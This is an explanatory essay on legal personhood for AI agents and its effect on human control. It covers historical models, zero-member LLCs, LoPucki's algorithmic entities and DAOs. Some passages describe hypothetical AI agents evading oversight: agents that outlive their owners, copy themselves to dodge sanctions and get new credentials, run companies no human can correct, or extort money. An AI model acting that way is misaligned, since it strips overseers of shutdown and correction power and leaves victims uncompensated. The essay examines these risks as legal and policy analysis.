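# Would legal personhood for AI systems strengthen or weaken human control?

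## What is a legal person, and what counts as human control?

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Every human being is a legal person, and so are companies, states and many religious bodies. Cars and dogs are not, so when a dog bites a postman, the postman sues the owner. AI systems are not currently legal persons either. Some lawyers and officials want to give a legal identity to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as buying, contracting or writing software, without approval of each step. A Delaware draft bill of June 2026 goes some way in that direction, with a new type of company that an AI agent would manage. Whether legal identity would give people more or less control over AI depends heavily on which rights and duties it includes, because these have never been the same for every legal person.

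### A bundle with separable parts

Under the traditional definition, anything that holds or could hold a legal right or duty is a person, and everything else is a thing. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, calls this the Orthodox View in *Legal Personhood* (2023) and argues that it classifies real cases badly. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks very much like a right, yet lawyers class them as property. Animal welfare statutes protect animals' interests much as rights do, but courts still class a cow as a thing. Kurki instead proposes a Bundle Theory, in which personhood is a cluster of separate "incidents", such as the capacity to own property or liability to punishment. An entity that holds most of them is a legal person, and one that holds only one or two may just be a thing with some protections,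 with no sharp line between the two.

Lawmakers' advisers think in similar terms. The Law Commission (2025), which recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations in its discussion paper *AI and the Law*, and accepts that different kinds of legal person can have different bundles, as Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) reports. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, give everyday examples. Children are persons, but cannot make contracts or start lawsuits on their own initiative. Companies can do both, but cannot marry, and EU law gives them no data protection rights. Seven parts of the bundle matter most for AI:

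| Part of the bundle | A newborn child | A company | An AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | No; it is itself property |
| Making contracts | Only through a representative | Yes, through its managers | No; its deals bind whoever uses it |
| Suing | Only through a representative | Yes, through its managers | No |
| Being sued | Yes, for example over a contract in the child's name | Yes | No |
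| Being punished | No | Yes, mainly by fines | No |
| Protection from harm or termination | Strong | Weak; the state can dissolve it | None of its own |
| Political rights, such as voting | No | Normally no | No |

Kurki also separates holding rights from acting on them, using two imaginary people. Mari, an infant, can own a house and have a contract in her name. Nobody may own her, and anyone who injures her may have to compensate her. This is passive legal personhood, which requires no skill or understanding. Solveig, an adult, has everything Mari has, but she also manages her own affairs without a representative and can be held responsible in court for what she does, which makes her an active legal person as well.

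Most designs for AI personhood would reverse Mari's position by letting an AI trade, sign contracts and owe money while giving it little or no protection for its own sake. An earlier chapter, Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, explains why this is coherent. An AI whose welfare does not matter in itself could not be a purely passive person like Mari, since there would be nobody to protect. It could still be an active one if it can carry out duties or manage property and contracts. It would not need to understand a contract the way a human does, as long as its business partners could rely on it to adjust its later behaviour to what it signed.

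Legal duties and capacities can be separated, but some still depend on others. A duty to pay damages is worth little if whoever owes them cannot own property. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell the victim to claim against the car, but the victim would have nothing to collect if the car owned nothing. A defendant with too few assets to pay what a court awards is called judgment-proof.

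### Natural and juristic persons

Lawyers divide legal persons into two kinds. A natural person is one that the law recognises for its own sake, which today means a human being. A juristic person, such as a company, exists because a legislature found it useful. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes that people arguing about AI give both kinds of reason and often mix them. Some want a convenient defendant, while others think a sufficiently humanlike machine would deserve recognition. He thinks most legal systems could already grant legal personhood to an AI, but none has to.

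The reason for granting legal personhood does much to determine what it includes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two acts that could both be called "giving rights" to an AI. A legislature that creates a juristic person considers what suits the public. It can grant the right to contract but withhold free speech, and it can change its mind later. A state that recognises a natural person considers what that being is owed, and the rights come as a package: life, due process, freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience. International law leaves states almost no room to withdraw that recognition. On this account, corporate status is not a step towards human status, because a corporation cannot become a natural person through good conduct.

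Whether an AI is a juristic or a natural person makes a large difference to human control. Alexander and Simon argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that juristic personhood raises no special problem about switching an AI off, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. If an AI were a natural person, switching it off would create a conflict between its rights and the human right to safety, and someone would have to justify it.

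*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the division as a leftover from the search for an essence of personhood. It argues that communities confer every kind of personhood, and that the useful question is which obligations to attach to which AI in which setting. That may be right as philosophy, but human rights treaties make one status much harder to take back than the other, and a legislator choosing between them would have to accept that difference.

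### Where the law starts

According to Alexander, Simon and Pinard, every court and legislature that had ruled on the matter as of 2025 treated AI systems as legal objects. They are property or part of a service. An owner may therefore switch off, retrain, sell or delete an AI, within the limits of contracts and regulation, without needing anyone's consent on the AI's behalf. Utah went further in 2024 and declared by statute that AI systems are not persons. Novelli and colleagues expect courts elsewhere not to grant personhood until a legislature acts.

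Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI, so the law has to attribute its acts to someone else. Chesterman compares the AI to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. When a bank's trading software buys shares faster than any human could follow, each trade is the bank's, made with the bank's money. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about automated driving, blame depended on what the driver and the companies involved had done, and the car itself could not be held liable.

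This works less well as AI systems become harder to predict. The Law Commission imagines a cleaning robot that passes every test, goes on sale, and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The makers might argue that the injury was unforeseeable. That defence could fail, since even a very unlikely harm can count as foreseeable, but they might still avoid liability by showing that they took all reasonable precautions. The infant would then receive no compensation. The commission adds that many harms caused by humans also go uncompensated, so a gap of this kind is not automatically a defect in the law.

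Ownerless agents are a harder case. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI that earns enough to rent its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes damage, there is no person to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to prevent this with a registry that would refuse any agent without a clear owner. An agent that lost its owner would lose its credentials, and systems under the scheme would then deny it access. The proposal leaves open whether such an agent should instead become a legal person.

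### Who pays, and who may sue

Limited liability means that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose no more than they invested. Suppose Mary invests $10,000 in Mary Inc., and a court orders the company to pay a customer $1 million. The customer can take everything the company has, so Mary loses her $10,000, but she keeps her house. In English law, companies had to register with the state in return for this protection, and the Law Commission has asked whether the owners of an AI with legal personality should have some form of it, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports. Limited liability is the most familiar liability shield, which is any legal arrangement that keeps victims from reaching the assets of the people behind an entity.

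Veil piercing is the exception. If Mary had emptied the company's account into her own to cheat the customer, a court could disregard limited liability and make her pay. Courts reserve this for fraud and similar abuse, so if a company runs out of money without such abuse, its creditors usually aren't paid in full.

Standing is the right to bring a claim before a court. If a careless driver injures the infant Mari, the claim is hers, although an adult brings it on her behalf. If the driver hits a dog, the claim belongs to the dog's owner. The law currently treats an AI like the dog, so if someone damages it, the claim belongs to the company that owns it.

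### The four parts of human control

"Control" needs the same unpacking as "person". It has four parts:

- **Accountability:** a human, or an organisation answerable to humans, pays or is punished for harm an AI does.
- **Shutdown authority:** an owner, an official or a court has the legal power to stop the AI from running.
- **Correction:** someone has the power to retrain, modify, restrict or replace the AI.
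- **Revocability:** a legislature or court can take a legal status back after granting it.

Today, ownership of an AI system gives the owner the authority to shut it down and correct it. Revocability does not yet apply, because AI systems have no legal personhood to revoke.

A single reform can push these in opposite directions. For example, a law might give delivery robots their own bank accounts and forbid anyone to disable them. A pedestrian injured by a robot could then sue it and collect from its account, without having to prove whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the operator was careless. This would make payment easier but shutdown much harder. In an extreme case that Kurki's 2019 chapter mentions in passing, the law treats an attempt to shut a robot down as attempted homicide. Even the easier payment might not amount to accountability, because if the money was the robot's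 own, the people who built it would lose nothing and have less reason to build the next one more carefully.

People can also have the power to shut down an AI system without the power to correct its individual decisions. Kurki considers a bank that sets up a subsidiary, lets an AI run it, and gives up any say over individual trades. The bank can still close the subsidiary, but it cannot stop or undo one bad trade. A board with the power to cancel large trades would restore some of the ability to correct the AI, but would not change the bank's limited liability for the subsidiary's debts.

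Revoking an AI's legal personhood is different from shutting the AI down, so dissolving a company does not by itself solve the off-switch problem. Alexander, Simon and Pinard say that an AI is never identical with a juristic person set up around it. When a court dissolves an AI-run company, the company's contracts and bank account end, but the software keeps running until someone with access to the servers stops it. Alexander and Simon also argue that even an AI with the irrevocable rights of a natural person could lawfully have a mandatory off-switch. An off-switch suspends the system and keeps its stored state so that it can restart, whereas deletion destroys that state. They compare suspension to quarantine or pre-trial detention, which the law already allows for humans. No court has tested the comparison, but if it holds, people could lose the power to revoke an AI's personhood and still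 have the authority to shut it down.

### Why "yes or no" is the wrong comparison

All this makes "should AI be a legal person?" a poor question to put to a legislature. Kurki's 2023 book grades AI personhood along three dimensions: how separate the AI's assets and debts are from its owner's, how far others can cancel what it does, and how much responsibility falls on it instead of on someone else. Each has three levels, which gives 27 combinations. Some make no sense, such as an AI that must pay full compensation but owns nothing, but many do. Leibo and colleagues similarly use the phrase "sanctionability without suffrage" to describe an AI that a court could punish but that has no vote.

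A serious objection, from Alexander, Simon and Pinard, is that the law must choose between object, juristic person and natural person, and that hybrids break down. Their main example is American slavery, in which the law treated enslaved people as property for most purposes but as persons when punishing them. Legal theorists have also complained that a bundle with unclear boundaries gives courts little guidance, and Raffael Fasel has proposed a clearer test, under which a legal person is whatever holds fundamental rights.

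These are reasons to be careful about mixing the categories. But a yes-or-no question about AI personhood is still too crude, because by Alexander, Simon and Pinard's own account, what juristic personhood includes is a policy choice. One statute might let an AI manage a company's money while the company's human owners stay liable for the debts and a court can dissolve the company on request. Another might give an AI permanent title to its assets, with no owner and no procedure for revoking its status. Both statutes would create a legal person, so a count of jurisdictions for and against AI personhood would count them the same way.

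## How does the law keep people in charge of companies, ships, idols and rivers?

Writers on AI personhood have discussed five older models that a legislature could copy when drafting a status for AI. Companies, ships, Hindu deities and rivers have all owned property or been sued in their own names, and Roman law let enslaved people run businesses with their owners' money. How far each model preserves human control depends on who acts for the entity, who pays for the harm it causes, and who can stop or end it.

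### The company

Medieval guilds and church bodies already had a form of legal personality, but an ordinary business was just an extension of its owners. As Scherer (2016) explains in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, anyone who won a lawsuit against the business could therefore go after everything its owners had. People invested only where they could keep a close watch, so a business rarely had more than a handful of owners and struggled to raise money for anything large. Colonial trade and the Industrial Revolution needed far more capital than such businesses could raise. The modern corporation solved this problem by combining separate legal personhood with limited liability for its owners.

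A company can act only through people. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the managers and owe a duty of loyalty to the company. If a company lorry hits a cyclist, the company pays from its own assets. But limited liability does not protect a careless driver or a director who commits fraud, and a court can hold either personally responsible. Shareholders can vote to dissolve the company. An unpaid creditor can ask a court to wind it up, which means selling its assets, paying its debts as far as the money goes, and closing it.

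Lawyers have never agreed on what a company is. In some of the theories that Chesterman reviews, it is shorthand for agreements among its members. In others it is a creation of the state, a view the US Supreme Court took in 1819 when it called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Realists believe that an organisation acquires its own interests and identity, and a few call it a moral person. Realism appeals more to theorists than to judges. In practice the state decides whether to recognise a company, which suggests that the state can also withdraw recognition.

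A legislature that gives AI systems a narrow legal status can't be sure it will stay narrow, because courts may expand it, as they did for American corporations. According to Alexander and colleagues, these corporations had long been able to sue, own property and hold copyrights. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the constitutional freedom of speech applies to them too, and in 2014 it held that privately held corporations have a right to exercise religion. Congress cannot undo the free speech ruling with an ordinary statute.

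Scherer dislikes *Citizens United* but thinks AI may eventually need something like the original corporate bargain. US product law often makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company took every care. Makers cannot control what an AI will learn after it goes on sale, so they have a strong incentive to restrict its learning, and the public may miss out on useful systems. Treating the AI as a separate person and capping what its makers and owners can lose would weaken the incentive to restrict learning.

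But Scherer's own history also suggests a drawback. Investors watched businesses closely when they could lose their houses, and limited liability let them stop. This mostly worked well for railways, because human managers watched them instead. It looks worse for an AI whose makers cannot predict its behaviour, because somebody needs to keep watching it after it is sold.

### The ship

Suppose a freighter rams a pier, and the freighter's owner is a shell company in a country that ignores foreign courts. The pier's owner could spend years trying to sue the right person. Maritime law offers a quicker route, an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), in which the ship is the defendant. A court in the port arrests the ship, so it cannot sail. The shipowner can then contest the claim, and usually gets the ship back by putting up security for the claim. If nobody comes forward, Leibo and colleagues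 explain, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claim from the proceeds.

A ship's captain and crew make the decisions and run it for the owner. Courts disagree about how seriously to take the idea of suing a ship. American courts have traditionally treated the ship as the wrongdoer. But in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, a case from the 1990s, Britain's House of Lords treated the shipowner as the real defendant, although the suit was formally against a ship.

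Maritime law also limits what the owner can lose. An owner who never appears in the case loses the ship, but the claimant must sue the owner separately to collect more than the ship is worth. An owner who does appear may still be able to rely on a statutory cap. Since 1851, US law has let owners who were not personally at fault limit most claims to the ship's value after the accident plus its freight charges, a total that can be very small if the ship sank. Many other countries follow a 1976 convention that bases the cap on the ship's tonnage.

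So a victim is more likely to collect something from a ship than from an absent owner, but may not collect everything. Suing the ship takes no power away from anyone. The owner can still repair, sell or scrap it, a court can hold it in port, and the ship has no right to exist that a lawyer could defend. Of the five designs, this one interferes least with shutdown and correction.

### The Roman slave

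A slave in Rome was property, but many slaves ran shops, farms and workshops. The owner would set aside a fund, the *peculium*, which the slave managed day to day but the owner still owned. If a slave with a fund worth 10,000 sesterces bought 15,000 sesterces' worth of wine on credit and could not pay, the seller could sue the owner, but could normally recover only up to the value of the fund. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, whom Chesterman quotes, calls this arrangement a "proto-limited liability company".

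The cap had exceptions, such as when an owner had authorised the purchase and so owed the full price. It also applied only to business debts, not to harm the slave caused. If Stichus broke a neighbour's arm or stole the neighbour's silver, the owner had to either pay the damages or hand Stichus over to the victim. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. This fund would cover accidents as well as debts, unlike the Roman one.

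The owner had almost total control over the slave. He could take back the fund, sell the slave or punish him, and no one could object on the slave's behalf. That control also makes the model very uncomfortable. Chesterman accepts that legislatures could create a similar fund today, but argues that long-discarded laws of slavery are not the strongest case for doing so. He also warns that comparing AI systems to oppressed humans can trivialise what those humans achieved by winning their rights.

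This is a good objection to treating Roman law as an authority. An arrangement's convenience to Romans is no evidence that it was just. The objection is much weaker against the fund itself, since a tenant's deposit or an escrow account works similarly and has nothing to do with slavery. The owner's unlimited power is harder to separate from slavery. If a future AI had interests that mattered morally, a law that gave its owner the same power would repeat the original wrong.

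### The Hindu deity

In India, a deity worshipped in a temple can own the land and money that worshippers dedicate to it. The High Court of Uttarakhand's *Mohd. Salim vs. State of Uttarakhand and Ors* (2017) collects the main precedents. In a 1969 tax case, the Supreme Court held that a Hindu idol can hold property and pay tax through its *shebait*, the person who manages that property. Under an older ruling, the property belongs to the idol only "in an ideal sense", and the shebait has powers like those of someone managing an estate for an infant heir. The judges also found an English parallel from the reign of Edward I, when the law treated a church as permanently under age.

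The deity is therefore a passive legal person, much like a baby who owns a house. When the shebait leases out temple land, the lease binds the deity and not the shebait, so any money owed under it comes from the temple's property. The shebait can use that property only for the purpose the donor gave it for.

A founder can create a new legal person by consecrating an image of a deity and dedicating property to it, without a legislature's approval. Some natural objects, which Hindus regard as self-revealed images, need no consecration. *Of Ebbs and Flows* (Jolly and Menon, 2021) notes that the Supreme Court has also recognised the Guru Granth Sahib, the holy book of the Sikhs, as a legal person.

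Ending an idol's legal personhood is harder than creating it. Indian courts can remove a shebait, the idol's manager, for misusing its property, but the idol remains a legal person. In its 2019 judgment on the disputed site at Ayodhya, the Supreme Court said that the legal personality created by an endowment continues even if someone destroys the idol. An AI-run company poses the reverse problem, because its software can outlast the legal person.

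### The Whanganui and the Ganges

On 20 March 2017, New Zealand enacted a statute that made the Whanganui River a legal person. On the same day, the High Court of Uttarakhand, in India, declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons too. The Indian rivers lost that status within four months, but the Whanganui still has it.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical claims against the Crown by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river. It recognises the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as an indivisible living whole with the rights, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Leibo and colleagues point out that this legal status does not depend on believing that the river is conscious. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care in return for what it has given them.

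Two people act for the river through an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, the Crown nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both people jointly. The appointees must act in the river's interests, and the country's Auditor-General audits them. A three-person advisory group supports them. A separate strategy group of up to 17 members includes representatives of iwi, councils, tourism, farming and an electricity company.

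The Act makes the office of Te Pou Tupua responsible for the river's liabilities, but the two guardians who hold it are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their powers. The Act excludes some liabilities connected with the riverbed and leaves others with the Crown. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists $80 million in redress for the Crown's past conduct, $1 million towards the legal framework, and a $30 million fund for the river's health and restoration. Applicants compete for grants from this fund, which does not compensate people whom the river harms. The guardians may use other donations and investment income for their own costs.

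Legal personhood gives the river only limited power. The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and nobody may sell or mortgage them while they remain riverbed. It does not own its water, and existing private property rights continue. Someone who wants to take water may need a permit from the authorities but does not need the guardians' consent. When officials make certain decisions that affect the river, they must recognise and provide for its status, but they keep their discretion. According to the NZ Herald, the guardians' first tests were the removal of some powerlines across the river and a change to the permit for a cycle bridge.

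New Zealand's Parliament could repeal the Act, as it could any other. But the river's status is part of a settlement that the Act describes as final, so repeal would break an agreement with the people who negotiated it. Parliament had made the Te Urewera forest a legal person in 2014, before the river, and it is still using the model. Land and Climate Review's *A longstanding battle* reports that it made the mountain Taranaki Maunga a legal person in January 2025.

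The Indian case began with a petition about state governments that had failed to protect the Ganges. The court complained that two of them would not cooperate in setting up a management board, and said that the rivers were losing "their very existence". It reasoned that if an idol can be a legal person for the sake of its worshippers, so can a sacred river. Cheema reports in *Rivers With Legal Rights of Humans* that the court put three officials in the position of parents to the rivers: the director of a national programme to clean up the Ganges, the chief secretary of Uttarakhand and the state's advocate general.

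Uttarakhand's government appealed. According to Firstpost's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring rivers Ganga and Yamuna*, its objections included the question of whether the families of people killed by a Ganges flood could claim compensation from the chief secretary. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 7 July 2017. Jolly and Menon record that this was only a stay pending the appeal, though the headline of one news report, *Rivers do not have same rights as humans* (2017), presented it as final. Jolly and Menon also criticise the High Court for granting vaguely defined rights without enough attention to the legal consequences. Eight years after the ruling, Tatsat Chronicle found that no government had implemented the idea.

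The legal status of the Ganges was easier to revoke than that of the Whanganui. The Supreme Court could suspend the Ganges ruling with a single order, before anyone had built institutions or transferred land based on it. The Whanganui's status came with land, money, offices and a political bargain, which make it work but also make it much harder to undo.

### Who decides?

| Entity | Who acts for it | Who pays for harm | Who can stop or end it |
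|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Directors, managers and staff | The company, plus any individual personally at fault | Shareholders, courts and the state |
| Ship | Captain and crew, for the owner | The ship's value; the owner too, often up to a cap | The owner can scrap it; a court can arrest and sell it |
| Roman slave with a fund | The slave | The owner: debts up to the fund's value; for injuries, payment or surrender of the slave | The owner |
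| Hindu deity | The shebait | The deity's property | Courts can replace the shebait; destroying the idol does not end the legal person |
| Whanganui River | Two appointed guardians | The guardians' office, with exclusions; the Crown keeps some liabilities | Parliament, by repealing the Act |

In every design that survives today, humans speak and decide for the entity. Chesterman thinks the comparison between companies and AI systems fails here. A company is a group of humans, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them, whereas an AI system is made by humans, and even they may not understand why it acts as it does. If an AI system became a legal person, the people behind it could use it to avoid responsibility.

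When a court orders a company to stop polluting, it relies on directors who understand the order and know they could go to prison for defying it. A fine gives managers a reason to behave better because they may lose their bonuses or jobs. These entities also stop acting when the humans who run them are removed. If a temple has no shebait to manage the idol's property, the idol can't sign leases. But an AI agent could keep signing contracts after its guardian resigned.

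A realist about companies might object that this exaggerates how much any human decides. A large firm can reach a decision that no single employee intended, and banks already leave individual trades to software. The objection is fair, and it makes the boundary less sharp than Chesterman suggests. But a court can order the bank's directors to switch the software off, and its engineers can do it. The comparison fails completely only when no such people exist, as in a company with no human member, which some lawyers think current statutes already allow.

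The Roman slave is the exception, because he made the deals himself. This makes slavery, the least defensible of the five models, the closest in structure to an AI agent. The fund determined how much a creditor could recover after a bad deal, but it did not control what the slave did. The owner prevented bad deals by supervising, threatening and rewarding a human being, who could be in only one place at a time and might hope to buy his freedom. An AI agent may work in a thousand places at once, and nobody can assume that it will respond to threats and rewards as a person would.

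### Which features carry over to AI?

Arrest would partly work for AI systems, though better on money and hardware than on software. A court could freeze an AI's bank account or order a hosting company to suspend the AI, and Leibo and colleagues would extend the maritime approach to agents with no known owner. A ship cannot copy itself, but Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI under sanction could do so and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another.

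Selling the arrested AI is a worse idea. When a court auctions a ship, the new owner brings in a new captain, and the ship is no more dangerous than before. If an AI has been defrauding its customers, an auction could pass the same behaviour on to the buyer. The price might also be close to zero if the AI runs on free, publicly available software. The court would usually do better to keep such a system switched off until someone had corrected it.

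A dedicated fund is the easiest feature to copy, and it doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. A regulator could make whoever runs the AI deposit money or buy insurance. It is harder to make sure the fund is large enough. A Roman wine seller could ask about Stichus's finances and refuse him credit if the fund looked too small, but a pedestrian can't check a delivery robot's fund before being knocked down. If the fund also caps what the people behind the AI have to pay, the pedestrian bears any loss it doesn't cover.

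A registered guardian would help courts and victims by giving them a named human to deal with, but the guardian's duty to the AI could weaken human control. Leibo and colleagues distinguish an owner, who may sell, modify or destroy their property, from a guardian, who must act for the benefit of a ward. The Whanganui River's guardians must act in the river's interests. This rarely threatens anybody, because protecting a river does not normally endanger the public. A guardian with the same duty towards an AI might have to fight a shutdown in court, even one that the public badly needed. To preserve human control, a statute would have to leave the AI in someone's ownership or make the guardian responsible primarily to the public.

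The guardian would also need the technical means to stop the AI. A shebait can refuse to sign a lease, and the Whanganui's guardians can refuse a proposal to lease out the riverbed. Neither lease can go ahead unless a human acts, but an AI agent will carry on by default, so its guardian would need access to the servers or a hosting company legally bound to obey the guardian's instructions.

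## Can an AI already run a company under existing law?

An AI agent can already make nearly all of a company's decisions, as long as the company's legal owner remains a person or another company. Lawyers disagree about whether that owner can then leave. In the United States the argument centres on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called "members", can arrange its management almost however they like. The contract that sets an LLC's internal rules is called its operating agreement.

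### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, proposed that software could run an LLC that had no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
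3. The founder transfers the program, and any hardware it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Suppose Mary does this with a program that sells online storage. The program is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the company's decisions are whatever the program produces. If the program orders more disk space, the company owes the bill, and nobody inside the company can overrule the order. The program does not need to be very clever. A company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, so Mary could hire a lawyer in advance to answer lawsuits.

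The third step matters most for human control, because in it Mary gives up her power to switch off or retrain the program. Once she has signed the program over, it belongs to the company, which the program itself runs, and she has no more right to alter it than a stranger does.

Most of the legal dispute is about the fourth step, because LLC statutes generally treat the loss of the last member as a reason to dissolve the company. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that the operating agreement can change or remove this rule. The model statute lists the rules that no agreement can override, and the 90-day rule is not among them.

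New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days, "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", to step in and continue the company. Mary might try writing in 500 years, but continuing a company through that representative is quite different from running one that is never meant to have a member again.

Mary cannot use the LLC's agreement to rule out every kind of dissolution. Under the model statute, a court or state officials can dissolve an LLC on certain grounds regardless of its operating agreement.

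### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer thinks AI may eventually need something like the original corporate bargain, but he doubts that existing law already lets an AI run a company without people. According to Bayern, Scherer objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons" and refers to a manager as "him or her", while the model statute provides for either members or managers to run an LLC. Scherer infers that legislatures wanted humans in ultimate control, and that a court would reject a company with nobody in it as an absurd result.

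Bayern replies that a definition at the start of a statute does not override the statute's later, specific rules on dissolution. Statutes also use "his or her" for companies, so the pronoun is weak evidence. And legislatures have considered companies without members, since Virginia lets people register an LLC before it has any.

Bayern probably has the stronger argument about the wording of the model statute. His Virginia example is weaker. It covers "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until somebody wants one, and he accepts that these are different from a company that runs itself. A legislature can let a company exist before it has its first owner without deciding that it never needs one.

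Bayern also doubts that anyone would be in a position to object. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. But the seller got the agreed price, and the neighbours have lost nothing. It is also unclear whether, if the court undid the sale, the seller would get the house back and keep the money. Bayern adds that one-person companies also once looked like a loophole and are now routine.

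The example favors his side because nobody in it has been hurt. Unpaid suppliers or a state official investigating fraud might just as easily bring the first case, and a judge would then have a much better reason to ask whether the company should exist.

Even if courts rejected the zero-member LLC, a founder could get close to it. She could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would have a member, as the statute requires, but neither would have a human member. Or she could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. The strangers would own the company but have practically no way to control it. A legislature that wanted to keep humans in charge would therefore have to require that a person have real power over the company, because a rule requiring only a member would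 be easy to satisfy on paper.

Bayern's view has some official support. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall Nay's earlier argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They offer the AIC as a supervised alternative.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that people can build such companies and thinks the consequences could be catastrophic. He finds Bayern's reading of the zero-member rules questionable but expects the pair of LLCs to work. He also tested part of the idea on ordinary corporations, which usually need a board of directors, by registering BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware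 issued the charter, and LoPucki concluded that the state's law does not require a human manager. This is decent evidence of what the registry accepts, but no judge had to decide whether the arrangement was valid.

He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program controls it and no human can intervene. A program that extorted money could already receive it in cryptocurrency. It would need an identity to rent a building or open a bank account, and a false human identity could always be exposed. Forming a company would give it a lawful identity for about $70.

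Bayern sees little extra danger in this, because a program can already do most of these things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a collaborator may refuse to do something monstrous and, unlike a program, can be imprisoned. A program can also copy itself into a new company much faster than a criminal can recruit a trustworthy partner.

LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to respond because companies can choose which jurisdiction's company law governs them. A company can register almost anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it is registered still governs who may run it. If Delaware banned algorithmic entities, one of them could merge into a new company in another state without moving a server or losing a customer, and Delaware's courts could not dissolve the new company. LoPucki checked eight foreign jurisdictions and found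 that six offered some way for companies to move both in and out, while China and Japan offered none.

Governments also earn money from company registrations, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that imposed strict rules could lose that income to a more lenient state and achieve very little, so LoPucki expects states not to impose them. He thinks a ban would fail unless nearly every jurisdiction adopted it.

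Companies run by AI could also be hard to find. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him without certified proof of his identity. Seventeen were willing to do it with no independent check on who he was. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make American companies disclose the people behind them had been stuck in Congress for nearly a decade, and he cited an estimate that gave an earlier version a 1 percent chance of passing.

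LoPucki was too pessimistic about whether a disclosure law could pass. Congress passed one, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which fits his account of how hard these laws are to sustain.

A larger gap in LoPucki's argument is that he assumes, without trying to prove it, that governments will fail to regulate the programs directly. If they succeeded, changing a company's registration would achieve much less. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever assets and operations a company has on its territory, wherever the company is registered. A company can move its registration to the Cayman Islands in a few days, but its program still has to run on somebody's computers, and a court where those computers are can order the operator to turn them off. Such an order would work best against a large model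 that needs a data centre. A small program with copies in several countries would be much harder to stop.

### What people have tried

The closest thing to an official experiment is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that holds money and carries out its decisions through programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). People usually vote on those decisions with digital tokens. Vermont allows an LLC to use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance, which Bayern takes as a sign that lawmakers welcome this kind of company. Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC. According to Dilendorf's *DAO Lawyers*, it must put "DAO" or a similar label in its name and list a registered agent with a street address in its filing, so suppliers can see what kind of business they are dealing with and claimants know where to send court papers. These laws let members govern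 through software, which is different from letting software replace the members.

Ooki DAO, which ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, had not registered as a company. Its founders first operated the platform through an ordinary LLC, then handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trading. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge in California held by default that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, and therefore a "person" that could be liable under commodities law. He fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

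The judgment against Ooki DAO applied to the organisation and did not order individual token holders to pay. The DAO's two founders had already agreed to a separate $250,000 settlement with the regulator. So people could not escape the law simply by not registering a company, and the regulator still found humans to pursue. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because people voted on the DAO's decisions and the judge ruled without hearing a defence from it.

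At Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in 2026, an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and names Luna as the owner. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the start-up Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that its AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers".

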